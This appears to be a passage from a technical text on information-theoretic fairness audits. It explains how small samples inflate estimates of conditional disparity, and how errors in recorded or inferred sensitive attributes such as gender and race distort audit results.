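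Suppose an auditor estimates I(Z;Ŷ|Xc) from raw frequencies in n records, and the critical feature divides people into k cells. Write |Z| and |Ŷ| for the number of values that Z and Ŷ can take. The estimate is too high on average by about

k (|Z| − 1)(|Ŷ| − 1) / (2n ln 2) bits

The formula comes from a standard test of independence. If Z and Ŷ are independent within each cell, then 2n times the estimated information in nats approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, whose average is k(|Z| − 1)(|Ŷ| − 1). Dividing by 2n gives the bias in nats, and dividing by ln 2 converts it to bits. For two groups and a yes-or-no decision:

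| Cells | Records | Average bias in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no conditioning) | 1,000 | 0.0007 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 0.003 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.072 |
| 100 | 50,000 | 0.001 |

With 100 cells and 1,000 records, a perfectly fair company would appear to have about 0.07 bits of conditional disparity, more than half of North Bank's real disparity of 0.119 bits. The formula underestimates the apparent disparity when cells are this small. With exactly ten people in each cell, and even odds for both gender and decision, the fair company would appear to have 0.094 bits on average.

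Nearly all of the 0.072 bits of false disparity must be synergy, because unique information cannot exceed the estimate of I(Z;Ŷ), which is only 0.0007 bits too high in this example. An auditor looking for masked discrimination could wrongly detect it in any small dataset by conditioning on enough features.

The same bias may affect the feature scores for the COMPAS records. The accuracy scores add up to I(Y;X|Z), about 0.078, where X has 108 possible combinations of values. With two racial groups, two outcomes and 5,334 records, the formula gives a bias of 0.029 bits. If Khodadadian and colleagues used raw frequencies, sampling bias could make up more than a third of the total if they reported bits, or about a quarter if they reported nats. In the federated experiments on Adult, which had only two banks and tens of thousands of records, the bias should be below 0.0001 bits.

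Subtracting the formula's value helps when cells are large. A safer method is to shuffle the recorded genders among people in the same cell, recalculate the information, and repeat this many times. Shuffling breaks any link between gender and decision within a cell but keeps the number of men and women in each cell the same. An estimate is evidence of disparity only if it is higher than nearly all the shuffled estimates. The usual chi-squared cutoff would be unreliable here. For 100 cells and 1,000 records it is 0.090 bits, below the 0.094 bits that chance alone produces on average in the example with ten people per cell.

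### Missing and mistaken sensitive attributes

All these calculations need records of Z. If the people who decline to state their race differ from those who answer, an audit of the complete records can be wrong even with a very large sample.

Random errors in Z make disparities look smaller. Suppose North Bank records the wrong gender for a random 10% of both men and women. The measured approval rates become 66% and 34% instead of 70% and 30%, and I(Z;Ŷ) falls by more than a third, from 0.119 to 0.075 bits, although the bank's decisions haven't changed. If the errors are unrelated to the decision and the features, they cannot increase I(Z;Ŷ), I(Z;Ŷ|Xc) or the unique information, so a disparity found in the exact distribution of such records is real and probably larger than it looks.

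This reassurance does not apply when race was not recorded and auditors guess it from addresses. Suppose a lender approves everyone in one district and refuses everyone in another, and race is unrelated to district. If the auditor assigns a different race to each district, the guesses will match the decisions perfectly and show 1 bit of disparity where none exists. If address is a critical feature, the error goes the other way, because the address determines the guessed race and I(Z;Ŷ|Xc) is therefore zero however the lender treats people of different races at the same address. Auditors who have to guess should check their guesses against a sample of people whose race is known, separately for approved and refused applicants.
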